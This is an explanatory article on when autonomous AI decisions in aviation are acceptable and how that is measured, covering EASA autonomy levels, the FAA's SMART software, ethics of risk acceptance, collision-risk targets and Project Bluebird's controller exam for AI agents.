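# Acceptable Decisions by Autonomous AI in Aviation, and How Acceptability Is Measured

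## Who decides in flight and air traffic control, and what is being handed to AI

An autonomous AI system in aviation makes and carries out decisions within set limits, without a person approving each one. Such a system might turn an airliner away from crossing traffic, break off a landing, or pick another airport when a storm closes the planned one. Pilots and air traffic controllers make these decisions today. Because the results affect passengers and other crews, regulators, researchers, pilots and controllers ask when a machine's decision would be acceptable and how to measure that. The answers depend largely on which decision is involved, because pilots and controllers have different authority, and the AI now entering service does work that mostly belongs to neither group.

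### One flight and the people who decide about it

Before an airliner leaves the gate in Dallas for Washington Dulles, a dispatcher at the airline plans the route and the fuel, and the captain agrees to the plan. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and also runs the country's air traffic control. Its traffic managers may hold the flight on the ground or send it on a longer route if too many aircraft are due in the same airspace at once. They manage the flow of traffic and do not steer individual aircraft.

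Once a flight is moving, the main decision-makers are the pilot in command, usually the captain, and the controller handling the flight at that moment. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on how the crew operates it. In an emergency, the pilot may break a flight rule as far as the emergency requires. The controller is responsible for many aircraft at once and issues instructions to keep them apart, either within one block of airspace or around one airport. The minimum distance the rules require between two aircraft, called separation, is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising height, and meeting either minimum is enough.

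Suppose the Dallas flight and an airliner going from New Orleans to Detroit are both at 35,000 feet over Tennessee. The controller works out that they will pass three miles apart in about ten minutes. Controllers call this a conflict, meaning that the aircraft are still properly separated but won't be if nothing changes. The controller can turn one aircraft, climb or descend one by 1,000 feet, or slow one down, and has to choose which aircraft to inconvenience. Timing matters because a turn moves an aircraft sideways only gradually. At roughly eight miles a minute, a jet that turns ten degrees is about five and a half miles to the side of its old track after four minutes, but less than three miles after two.

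The crew reads the instruction back and flies it. If the turn would take them into a thunderstorm, they can refuse, and the controller must find an alternative. Except in an emergency, they may not choose their own heading through the traffic, most of which they cannot see. The controller cannot fly the aeroplane. Software may help by proposing the turn. An advisory is a course of action that a system proposes to a pilot or controller. It leaves the decision, at least formally, with the person who receives it.

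At Dulles, the flight is two miles from the runway when the aircraft ahead is slow to clear it. The tower controller orders a go-around, in which the crew adds power, climbs away and comes round for another attempt. The captain can make the same decision without asking anyone, for instance because the aircraft is too fast or too high to land safely, or because the crew still cannot see the runway at the lowest height they may descend to without seeing it. The controller then has to fit an unexpected aircraft back into the queue.

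On the second attempt, a storm closes the airport and the crew must divert to another one. The controller can give them a route and tell them which airports are accepting arrivals. The captain decides where to go, usually with the dispatcher, weighing considerations as different as fuel, runway length, weather at the other airport, and whether the passengers can get home from there. The conflict over Tennessee had a numerical test of success. A diversion also has numerical limits, such as the fuel remaining, but several airports may satisfy all of them.

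### Carrying out a choice and making one

Machines have handled much of the work on a flight like this for decades. When the controller assigns a new heading, the pilot dials it in and the autopilot holds it. If the aircraft and runway are suitably equipped, the automatic landing system can land the aircraft in fog. In each case a person has already chosen the action and the machine carries it out. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, distinguishes this conventional automation from newer systems that learn from data. Engineers program conventional automation with exact instructions, which it follows as long as its inputs are stable, and a software analyst can explain every step, however complicated the code. Designers want the newer systems to form a decision and execute it together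 with a pilot or controller.

Machines were choosing some actions in the cockpit long before anyone talked of AI teammates. Airliners already carry a collision-avoidance system that selects a climb or a descent when another aircraft comes dangerously close, and the crew must normally follow that selection even against a controller's instruction. But this system uses fixed logic to choose from a few options in one kind of emergency. An AI system that selected a diversion airport would weigh many more factors, using a method its users may be unable to follow.

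The EUROCONTROL paper draws two conclusions from this. First, pilots cannot trace how a learned model reached its answer, however much theory they study, unless the designers add some layer of explanation, and pilots who do not come to trust the system will reject its advice. Second, the pilot's role changes. Crews now train to take over when automation fails, such as when an automatic landing goes wrong, but when a system shares the work, the crew and the system depend on each other.

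The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and regulates aviation safety in the EU, sorts AI into three levels according to how much of this passes to the machine. Level 1 is assistance, level 2 is human-AI teaming, and level 3 is advanced automation. The name of level 3 can mislead, because it covers the systems that go furthest beyond ordinary automation. Each level has two steps, which the EUROCONTROL paper paraphrases roughly as follows.

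| EASA level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, assistance | Supports people with machine learning, as some tools already do | Decides and acts |
| 1B, assistance | Works as a cognitive assistant, comparable to advanced automation support | Decides and acts |
| 2A, teaming (cooperation) | Completes tasks when the operator demands them | Sets the goal and directs the work |
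| 2B, teaming (collaboration) | Takes initiative, executes tasks, can negotiate over what to do | Works alongside it |
| 3A, advanced automation | Runs the operation | Oversees, and can intervene |
| 3B, advanced automation | Runs everything | Cannot intervene |

In the conflict over Tennessee, a level 1 system would show the controller that the two aircraft were going to pass too close, or suggest a turn. At 2A, the system would solve the conflict, perhaps after the controller told it to. At 2B, it could send the turn without being told to, while the controller dealt with something else. At 3A, it would handle all the traffic in the sector while a controller watched for exceptions, and at 3B nobody could step in.

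The paper places the critical threshold between levels 2A and 2B, because AI up to 2A is arguably just more automation, while a system that takes the initiative differs from anything in civil cockpits today. That is also roughly where AI becomes autonomous in the sense used here. The levels can be hard to tell apart in practice. The paper describes a prototype digital assistant for a remote control tower, where the controller works from somewhere other than the airport. The assistant takes on repetitive tasks and can perform certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. The controller steps in when something unusual happens, such as a go-around. The controller is officially in charge, which suggests level 2, but a controller who mostly watches and occasionally vetoes an action is already quite close to 3A.

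### The American planning software

The largest current deployment falls well short of that threshold. In June 2026 the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence, a Boston start-up, to build software called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, or SMART. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years and also covers a system to collect and supply the traffic data SMART needs. The FAA's award announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes a tool that analyses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to find congestion before aircraft depart. Guisbond reported in the trade publication The Air Current that the agency planned full implementation by the end of 2028.

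The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and announced on 10 November that it was extending the system to all 22 centres that control en-route traffic. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to local facilities, where managers make the final decision. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes the same process. An Ars Technica report, partly reproduced in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), says that local controllers decide instead. In all three accounts a person makes the decision, and the FAA has stated that SMART cannot take over control of an aircraft.

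SMART might lead someone to move the Dallas flight's departure by a few minutes or choose a different route. In the spring, in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave the similar example of software that spots a bunching of flights 45 days ahead, so that planners can shift some of them by five or ten minutes. SMART would not issue the turn over Tennessee, order the go-around or choose the diversion airport. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the software as a planning layer, with controllers still responsible for separation. That looks like level 1 on EASA's scale, which the FAA does not use for SMART.

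Before Air Space Intelligence was chosen as the supplier, it and Thales, one of its two competitors, also said the project would not replace controllers in the second-by-second decisions that keep flying safe (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*). Air Space Intelligence's earlier product, Flyways, has worked in a similar way at Alaska Airlines since 2021. It suggests routes to dispatchers, and Bret Peyton, a manager at the airline, said it does not decide which one a dispatcher uses (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*).

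These assurances leave out the software's large influence on which options people consider. Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, has described the change for users as a move from static displays to deciding "against a predictive picture", after ten or twenty years of working the old way. A dispatcher who chooses among options that software has found and forecast still makes the choice, but may never think of a good route that the software doesn't show. This influence is presumably part of what worried the House Democrats who asked Congress's audit office in October to examine SMART. Ortutay and Funk (2026), in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, quote the Democrats' letter, in which the lawmakers raise the possibility that the software could interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information. The lawmakers also complain that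 front-line staff had little or no input into the software's development and only limited training.

There is little evidence so far that SMART works. The FAA says that flights rerouted with the software's help each used almost 80 gallons less fuel and took 10 minutes less on average, but it counts only 180 of them. That is fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days between launch and the November announcement. The agency's own figures don't show how often specialists rejected a recommendation, or how often they were right to. Those rates would be more useful for judging the software's decisions.

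Three days after the expansion, a nationwide ground stop kept flights from departing for more than four hours, and some people suspected the new software. Officials ruled it out and pointed to problems with ageing air traffic control equipment, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026). Air Space Intelligence also denied any connection.

### Official plans, research and aircraft without crews

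Duffy set out the government's general position on 15 September, six days before the launch. AI would give controllers information, such as weather, but would not make operational decisions independently. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers*, quotes him as describing its arrival as "a slow roll into the airspace". AI's role was still advisory two months later. Ortutay and Funk wrote on 16 November that SMART makes recommendations to the humans in charge of flight control, though they added "at least not yet".

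The description of the rollout as a "slow roll" has proved less accurate. On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers wrote to Duffy and the FAA to request a pause, details of a planned 90-day evaluation, and the standards SMART had to meet before going nationwide. The FAA then announced the national expansion on day 50 of the rollout. If the evaluation began at launch, it had 40 days left to run. The FAA did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training in the announcement.

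AI that takes a larger share of the decision is mostly still in prototypes and studies. HAIKU, the EU-funded research project behind the EUROCONTROL paper, has built a cockpit assistant that helps a crew choose a new destination when weather or a closure rules out the planned one. The crew negotiates with it over much the same factors the captain of the Dallas flight would weigh, and stays in charge. Another assistant directs a lone pilot's attention to the right instruments after a sudden shock, when the pilot may be unable to think clearly for about 20 seconds. Licensed pilots and controllers have tried the project's prototypes in simulators. HAIKU also includes an early concept study of AI that controls drone traffic with very little human involvement.

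At a conference that EASA (2025) held in Cologne, Boeing presented its investigation of an AI system for taxiing (moving an aircraft on the ground). Participants also discussed how people could oversee level 3 AI at all.

People can still make the decisions when an aircraft has no pilot on board. China's aviation regulator certified the design of the EHang EH216-S, a pilotless two-seat air taxi, in October 2023, and in March 2025 it licensed two companies to operate it with passengers. The aircraft follows routes set in advance while staff monitor it from the ground. In November 2023, Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aeroplane, in the United States with nobody aboard and a remote pilot supervising. Much of what both aircraft did was carry out a plan that people had made, so neither is good evidence about how an AI would choose between two imperfect airports when fuel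 is running low.

A proposal to let AI issue the turn over Tennessee, or choose where the Dallas flight lands, raises three questions. The first is whether the system can decide well, and much of that can be tested, at least for the turn. The second is whether pilots, controllers and passengers accept its decisions. Peyton recalls that Alaska's dispatchers distrusted Flyways until they saw its results. This is evidence about their acceptance, and only indirectly about the quality of its routes. The third is whether people should accept the decisions. That is acceptability, which means that someone can justify the decisions to the people they affect. The lawmakers' complaint about staff who had little input and limited training is partly about acceptability, and a better record of saving fuel would not answer it.

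## What it means for a machine's decision to be acceptable

Researchers can study whether controllers accept a machine's advice by observing what they do with it or asking what they think of it. When software proposes a turn for a flight and the controller sends it to the crew, the controller shows acceptance as behaviour, which researchers can count from a computer log. If the same controller later rates the advice five out of seven on a questionnaire, the rating records acceptance as an attitude. A passenger survey may instead measure intention, such as whether someone says they would board an airliner with no pilot.

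These measures can give conflicting results. A controller handling fourteen aircraft may send a turn the software suggested, even if they think it clumsy, because they don't have time to find a better one. Controllers who dislike the software may therefore still accept 90 per cent of its suggestions. Similarly, a traveller who tells a survey they would never board a pilotless airliner may do so if the alternative costs $300 more, so pilotless flights could be full despite hostile survey results.

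Trust and comfort are both different from acceptance. Trust is the belief that a system is safe and reliable, while comfort is a feeling of ease. A passenger can believe that automatic landings are reliable and still feel nervous during one. A controller might believe that a system separates aircraft flawlessly and still refuse to work with it, because they think a person should be responsible for each instruction. EASA has asked aviation professionals about comfort, trust and acceptance separately.

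All of these are facts about people, whereas acceptability is a standard for the decision. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, makes this distinction for technologies in general. Social acceptance means that a community accepts or merely tolerates a technology, while ethical acceptability concerns the moral issues the technology raises. A single decision needs a narrower standard: the justification owed to the people it affects must be sound, given what the decision-maker could have known, what alternatives were available, and who would bear the burdens.

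Aviation regulators use "acceptable" in another sense, applying it to the safety of a whole system, with officials deciding what is acceptable. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, has had states set an "acceptable level of safety performance". SM ICG, a group through which aviation authorities cooperate on safety management, defines this as the minimum level of safety performance of a state's civil aviation, or of a service provider. In a paper to ICAO, several states describe it as a level that state authorities agree on, but complain that the word "acceptable" implies that a country's aviation must fall into one of two categories. An ICAO panel later found that states were interpreting the term inconsistently and drafted a proposal to remove it.

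### Four cases from ordinary automation

Accidents involving conventional automation show that people can reject an acceptable decision. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft converged over Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision-avoidance systems selected a descent for a Boeing 757 and a climb for a Russian Tupolev. The 757's crew followed their instruction, so that decision was both acceptable and accepted. The Tupolev's crew rejected an acceptable decision when they instead followed the controller, who had noticed the conflict late and told them to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Despite the outcome, the decision for the 757 to descend remains acceptable because it was the right choice given the information the system had.

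In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter indicated that it was practically on the runway. A second, working altimeter showed that the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 feet up. The automatic throttle cut the power to idle, and the crew let it, apparently without noticing how much speed they were losing until it was too late. Nine people died. The throttle's decision was unacceptable, even though it was accepted in the sense that nobody intervened in time. A log of unopposed machine actions can contain many such unacceptable decisions.

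The remaining combination is a bad decision that people reject. In October 2018, software on a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The pilots rightly rejected what the software was doing and countered it more than 20 times, but they couldn't stop it. They lost control, and 189 people died.

### From acceptance to acceptability

These cases don't refute the more careful claim that a decision is acceptable if informed people accept it. The argument for that claim has four premises.

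1. A decision is acceptable if someone can justify it to the people it affects.
2. Those people are the best judges of which risks and burdens are worth bearing.
3. If they know the relevant facts and can refuse without penalty, their acceptance shows that they find the justification good enough.
4. Everyone the decision affects has accepted it on those terms.
5. Therefore, the decision is acceptable.

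The Amsterdam crew did not know what the throttle was doing, so their case is not a counterexample. The argument is also appealing because it leaves people in charge of the risks they run, but actual acceptance seldom meets its conditions.

Acceptance is most plainly a poor guide to acceptability when people lack information. Taebi describes a case in Louisiana in which a company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did. The company had not told them that the plant would enrich uranium, which carries radiation risks, and it never gave them a numerical estimate of the danger. The controllers and managers who receive SMART's recommendations are much better informed, because they know what sort of software it is. But if they don't know how often its recommendations turn out to be poor, their willingness to follow them is weak evidence that they should.

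Habit is harder to detect. Research described by Leiden University found that people talk less about a risk when they think it is more socially acceptable. A small effect remained after accounting for people's willingness to take the risk and how serious they thought it was. The research covered recreational risks, so it only suggests that the same may happen in a control room. A controller who has accepted 5,000 advisories without trouble has little reason to discuss the next one with a colleague, so a fault that emerges only when people compare their experiences would stay hidden.

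An uneventful run of 5,000 advisories is evidence in the software's favour, and Alaska's dispatchers may have been right to warm to Flyways once they saw its results. But the logs can look the same whether people accept advice out of habit or because they have learned that it is good. Telling the two apart requires checking whether people still reject bad advice, which is part of what makes their acceptance warranted.

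The third premise also requires that people can refuse without penalty. A dispatcher whose manager counts overrides can't, and neither can a controller who expects a bad appraisal for switching the software off. Taebi similarly worries that countries may agree to store other countries' nuclear waste because of an imbalance of economic or political power. Taebi regards compensation as legitimate when a community takes on risks for the benefit of others, but cites a warning from Hannis and Rawles that it can become a bribe. Higher pay for controllers who work alongside an autonomous system might be fair compensation for a harder job, but it might also discourage them from reporting the system's faults.

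An AI system's decisions in flight can also affect people on the ground. Airliner accidents in 2025 killed more than 400 passengers and crew and another 33 people on the ground, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures in InTravelReport's *Flight Safety Foundation warns of rising risk in mixed-use airspace* (2026). The passengers had chosen to fly, but if an AI system sends a damaged aircraft over a suburb to reach a longer runway, the residents share the risk without having agreed to it. Similarly, in the Louisiana case, the company consulted communities some distance away but not those closest to the proposed plant.

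A defender of the argument can say that these problems call for better procedures, such as publishing the error rates, protecting staff who object, and consulting residents. Taebi agrees that some of the problems come from how a consultation works, but thinks that no consultation could solve others, such as justice to future generations, who cannot take part. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, a study of three projects that turned waste water into drinking water, also concludes that even an ideal participation strategy cannot ensure ethical acceptability.

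If a crew has four minutes to choose an airport, nobody can consult the people living near each one. At most, those people or their representatives can agree beforehand to the rules for choosing. Their acceptance would cover only the rules, so someone would still have to show that the system had applied them properly to that flight.

### Acceptability without acceptance

Because acceptance can go wrong in so many ways, one could argue for dropping it from the standard. On this view, a decision's acceptability doesn't depend on people's opinions, just as the distance between two aircraft doesn't. Überlingen supports this view, because the instruction for the Tupolev to climb was right even though the crew refused it. So does the possibility that a few residents under a flight path are right and everyone else is wrong.

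Taebi thinks this goes too far and criticises work on the ethics of technology for leaving out the opinions of the people affected. He gives three reasons for including these opinions: people have a right to know about and consent to risks that others impose on them, a democracy has to respect a variety of moral values, and those affected have local knowledge that analysts lack.

Someone who believes in independent standards can still use local knowledge. If a controller objects to an advisory because gliders gather near a certain ridge on summer weekends, the objection is evidence about the traffic, but the gliders make the advisory bad whether or not the controller objects. Emotions can also be evidence. Roeser argues in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* that emotional responses to risk can draw attention to moral features that people would otherwise miss. Passengers who fear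 an aircraft that nobody can overrule may have noticed something important about control, even if they overestimate the chance of a crash.

Consent is harder to accommodate. A company might test an autonomous landing system on two flights, one with passengers who agreed to take part and one with passengers who know nothing about the test. The physical risk is the same, but only the second group can complain that they didn't consent. In this case, the passengers' acceptance is part of what makes the decision acceptable. But acceptance can't be necessary in every case. Taebi cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that informed consent gives each person a veto, and that it is unrealistic to give one to everyone an engineering project affects.

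People's values also matter. Suppose two airports are equally safe for the Dallas flight's diversion. Most passengers could get home tonight from one of them, while the other has somewhere suitable for a passenger in a wheelchair to stay. Choosing the better airport requires knowing what the passengers need and care about. A majority can be mistaken, as the independent view holds, but a standard that ignored these preferences would leave out part of what the decision depends on.

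Taebi proposes combining the two through wide reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls introduced and Norman Daniels developed. It works on three levels: people's considered judgements about particular cases, the principles that seem to guide those judgements, and general moral theories. Participants move between the levels, revising whichever does not hold up under scrutiny, until all three fit together.

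In air traffic control, the process might begin when controllers object that it is wrong for an autonomous system to keep turning the same small airline's aircraft, even though this saves the most fuel overall. They could replace the principle of saving fuel with one that also spreads the delays. Or they might find from the data that the airline flies more of the routes that cross busy traffic, and withdraw part of the complaint. Theories of fairness would help them decide whether that explanation is good enough.

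van de Poel (2016), in *A Coherentist View on the Relation Between Social Acceptance and Moral Acceptability*, draws the line differently. As Taebi reports his position, people reach acceptance by fitting principles and theories to the judgements they already hold, whereas acceptability requires them to criticise those judgements too. Taebi himself places acceptance at the level of judgements and acceptability at the level of theory. Van de Poel's version seems more useful for a control room, where the doubt is often whether a judgement that everyone shares would survive criticism. Taebi also mentions an alternative from Jürgen Habermas, who looks for impartiality in the process of discussion. Rawls looks for it in the people who make the judgements.

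None of these methods guarantees agreement. Taebi concedes that his use of the equilibrium still needs empirical testing and that people may never reach a consensus, though he thinks the attempt would at least show why they disagree. For his main example, a shared nuclear waste repository, he suggests asking participants to answer as if the waste were coming to them. Airline staff writing rules for diversions could similarly imagine that they live beside the runway.

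### How much risk is acceptable

Engineers and economists have tried to answer part of this question by measurement. In his 1969 article *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr argued that society reaches an acceptable balance of benefit and accidental death by trial, error and correction. If so, accident records and spending can reveal what people accept, an approach called the method of revealed preferences. Someone applying it to flying would start from figures like those in Airways' *IATA 2025 Safety Report*, which gives eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or about one in every 4.8 million. They would conclude that the risk is worth it to passengers, who know that airliners occasionally crash and keep buying tickets.

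The inference is weak because passengers may not know the risk and may have no practical alternative to flying. Starr noted that authorities or dogma can also influence which involuntary risks the public accepts.

The alternative is to ask people, which gives stated preferences. In the late 1970s, psychologists had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, which counts against the assumption that current risks are the ones society has chosen. They said higher risks would be acceptable for activities they saw as more beneficial, but they didn't see those activities as currently riskier. Their views also depended on qualities of the risk other than the number of deaths. When other researchers repeated the study with a varied group of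 Americans almost 40 years later, people ranked the risks in nearly the same order, and dread and uncertainty still explained the pattern. An unfamiliar AI system that passengers can't control might well rate high on both.

Revealed preferences are a form of acceptance as behaviour, and stated preferences are a form of acceptance as attitude. Both are subject to the problems of missing information and people being left out.

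Regulators still need a numerical limit. The best known in aircraft design is one in a billion per flight hour, the maximum average probability allowed for a failure that would likely destroy the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers of large aeroplanes, traces this limit to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems, so they set a limit of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible failures of this severity and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion hours. In *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance, regulators acknowledged that they had assumed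 the figure of 100 "arbitrarily".

The limit for all system failures is one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Boeing's figure for 2018 was 71.4 million flight hours, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, so the limit would allow about seven severe accidents a year from system failures alone. The actual average in the ten years to 2018 was about five fatal accidents a year from all causes. The limit looked strict in the 1960s, but it would now permit more accidents than the industry has, partly because there is so much more flying.

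The FAA keeps these old values because the safety that manufacturers have achieved with them, along with fail-safe design, "continues to be acceptable", which is close to Starr's reasoning. It does not treat the numbers as goals for the accident rate, and it warns that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is insufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. The guidance mentions people outside the aircraft, but its examples are mechanics and other ground staff, not residents below. Residents will matter more for electric air taxis. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to those that carry passengers over congested areas.

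### A collision target, worked through

Air traffic control has a separate safety target that relates more closely to the decisions an AI controller would make. It limits collision risk to 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft need approved equipment to use the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) divides this risk into two parts. Technical risk comes from problems such as inaccurate altimeters and has its own limit of 2.5 per billion hours. Operational risk comes mainly from mistakes by pilots and controllers, which analysts convert into the minutes an aircraft spent at the wrong height and the levels it crossed without protection. A mathematical model then treats aircraft as boxes and estimates how often two boxes would overlap.

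Multiplying the target rate of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours by the hours flown in a year gives the number of fatal accidents the target allows that year. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), from a group that monitors airspace safety in Asia and the Pacific, gives 2,343,365 flight hours for Chinese airspace in 2025. For that many hours, the target allows about 0.012 fatal accidents a year, or one every 85 years. The interval is longer for other regions because aircraft fly fewer hours there.

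| Airspace, 2025 | Flight hours | Limit allows one fatal accident every | Estimated risk implies one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,343,365 | 85 years | about 460 years |
| Australia and neighbouring Pacific airspace | 1,354,591 | 148 years | about 330 years |
| Indonesia | 852,382 | 235 years | about 540 years |

Such rates are too low to confirm by counting collisions, so the estimates depend on the model and on people reporting their mistakes. Airspace can also stay open when its estimated risk is above the limit. On the routes between North America and Hawaii, the estimated risk was 15.1 per billion hours in 2024 and 6.4 in 2025, both above the limit, and traffic kept flying while controllers worked to reduce the errors.

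### Why a system target does not settle one decision

The target limits an average over millions of flight hours, which a single bad decision barely changes. Suppose an autonomous system in Chinese airspace accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident between two airliners to save one of them a minute, even though a safe turn is available. That risk uses less than 0.01 per cent of the year's allowance, so the region would still meet its target comfortably. But the passengers would have good reason to object, because the system exposed them to an avoidable risk for very little benefit.

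Errors that are caught in time may add nothing to an estimate of collision risk. ICAO lists 86 reported height deviations in 2025 at the point where controllers in Incheon, South Korea, and Shanghai hand aircraft to each other. Most were errors in the handover. The receiving controllers caught every one before the aircraft entered their airspace, so the 86 deviations added nothing to the estimated operational risk. Counting them as zero is sensible when estimating collision risk, but it would be a mistake when judging the decisions of whoever made the errors, especially if a machine made them and people had to catch them.

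Conversely, a controller on the Hawaii routes in 2024 could give a sound instruction in airspace that was three times over its limit. The target also covers only fatal collisions, not delays, wasted fuel, or whether one airline's flights bear most of the inconvenience. Judging the turn over Tennessee requires knowing which other turns were possible and how each would have affected the people aboard both aircraft.

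## Correct decisions and safe practice in air traffic control

A controller can keep two aircraft the required distance apart and still have handled them unsafely. A good controller plans for the possibility that the wind will be stronger than expected or that one aircraft will climb more slowly. Radar records show only how close the aircraft came, not how close they would have come in either case.

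### A climb that depends on the forecast

Suppose that aircraft A is level at 30,000 feet. Aircraft B is at 24,000 feet, and its pilot wants to climb to 35,000. Their tracks cross, and both aircraft will reach the crossing point in six minutes. The controller expects B to climb at 2,000 feet a minute. At that rate B will be 1,000 feet above A after three and a half minutes, long before the two are near each other, so the controller clears B all the way to 35,000.

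If B climbs as expected, the decision meets every numerical minimum. But if B is heavy and climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, it reaches A's height after six minutes, just as the two aircraft cross. The controller could instead clear B only to 29,000 feet until they have passed each other.

| B's average climb, feet per minute | B's height at the crossing if cleared to 35,000 feet | B's height at the crossing if cleared to 29,000 feet |
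|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35,000 (5,000 above A) | 29,000 (1,000 below A) |
| 1,500 | 33,000 (3,000 above A) | 29,000 (1,000 below A) |
| 1,000 | 30,000 (same height as A) | 29,000 (1,000 below A) |
| 500 | 27,000 (3,000 below A) | 27,000 (3,000 below A) |

If the tracks cross at right angles and both aircraft fly eight miles a minute, the clearance to 35,000 feet causes a loss of separation whenever B's rate of climb averages between about 780 and 1,260 feet a minute. The clearance to 29,000 feet is safe at any rate of climb.

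Clearing B to 29,000 gives what controllers call ensured separation, which means the aircraft will stay separated even if the forecast is wrong and the controller gives no further instruction. If the radio fails a minute later, B still levels off beneath A, whereas after a clearance to 35,000 the controller could no longer stop the climb. B's crew could still climb through 29,000 by mistake, but separation no longer depends on a climb rate that the controller can only estimate.

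According to Karp and Iannotta in the magazine *Aerospace America*, controllers have to estimate wind strength, how fast a pilot will climb or descend, and an aircraft's cruising speed. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) adds the aircraft's weight and the airline's procedures to this list.

With the safer clearance, B has to fly level for a while below its intended height, and the controller has to make another radio call. A controller with time to spare might turn A to pass behind B, so that B can climb without stopping. All three decisions would probably keep the aircraft properly separated, but clearing B straight to 35,000 feet is a poor decision even though it usually turns out fine. The 757's descent at Überlingen was the right decision, although it ended in disaster.

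### A trainee exam adapted for machines

The outcome of one flight reveals little, so researchers in Britain have asked experts to examine how AI systems control traffic. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control. It builds AI programs, called agents, that choose instructions for aircraft, and tests them in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of UK airspace.

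*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's exam, Machine Basic Training, which the researchers adapted from the five-month course that NATS gives every new trainee. Trainees study subjects such as weather and aviation law in the classroom and work through about 30 simulator exercises in an invented block of airspace called Medway, with someone playing the pilots. UK regulations set the course's objectives. Over a year, the researchers held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide which objectives a machine should have to meet.

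Instructors grade human trainees on six competencies, and the assessment for machines keeps four of them. Safety covers whether the aircraft stayed at least the minimum distance apart and whether the controller ensured that separation. Controlling covers technique, such as turning aircraft A behind aircraft B so that B can climb. Planning means noticing early that the two aircraft will meet and preparing for it. Coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next controller at the agreed place and height.

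The researchers left out communication and human factors. Communication includes using standard radio phrases and checking that pilots repeat instructions correctly. The agents instead send text in a fixed format through the simulator's software. Human factors covers a trainee's attitude to training and how well they recover from mistakes. The researchers plan to work out what these qualities should mean for a machine.

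The machine version is also easier because the heights at which aircraft must leave the sector are fixed in advance, so the agent doesn't have to negotiate them with a neighbouring controller. Researchers can also switch off the wind for an agent that cannot cope with it. A machine that passed would therefore have shown less than a trainee who passes the NATS course, and even those trainees need further training before they can control real traffic.

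Agents can practise on the 30 or so training exercises, but the researchers hold back three 30-minute exercises for the exam. An instructor watches the agent control the traffic, then writes a report and gives each competency one of four grades: fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A grade of "partly achieved" means that there were significant errors and cause for concern.

A separate assessor then reads the reports from all three exercises and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no pass mark. The assessor looks into every grade below the top one, and will usually forgive an isolated slip but not a repeated error. The agent must be satisfactory in all four competencies to pass.

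The designers of the exercises placed the conflicts by hand, so a small difference in how the digital twin flies an aircraft could remove a conflict or add one. To check, the researchers took the instructions that trainees had given in 46 runs on the college's simulator and replayed them in the digital twin. The average sideways error was about a quarter of a mile or less in each exercise. Between 92 and 100 per cent of aircraft stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of their original paths, which is half the separation minimum. The researchers checked the other aircraft individually and found that the replay had not created or removed any conflicts.

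### What happened to Hawk and Falcon

The project entered two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers, talking to instructors and studying the training material. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens routes and gets aircraft to their cruising heights sooner. Falcon uses optimisation. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and heights, then repeatedly varies the plans and keeps the changes that improve their scores for safety and efficiency.

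Instructors examined both agents in January 2025 and a revised version of Hawk in August. In the table, a competency counts as passed if the assessor marked it satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Competencies passed | Competencies failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

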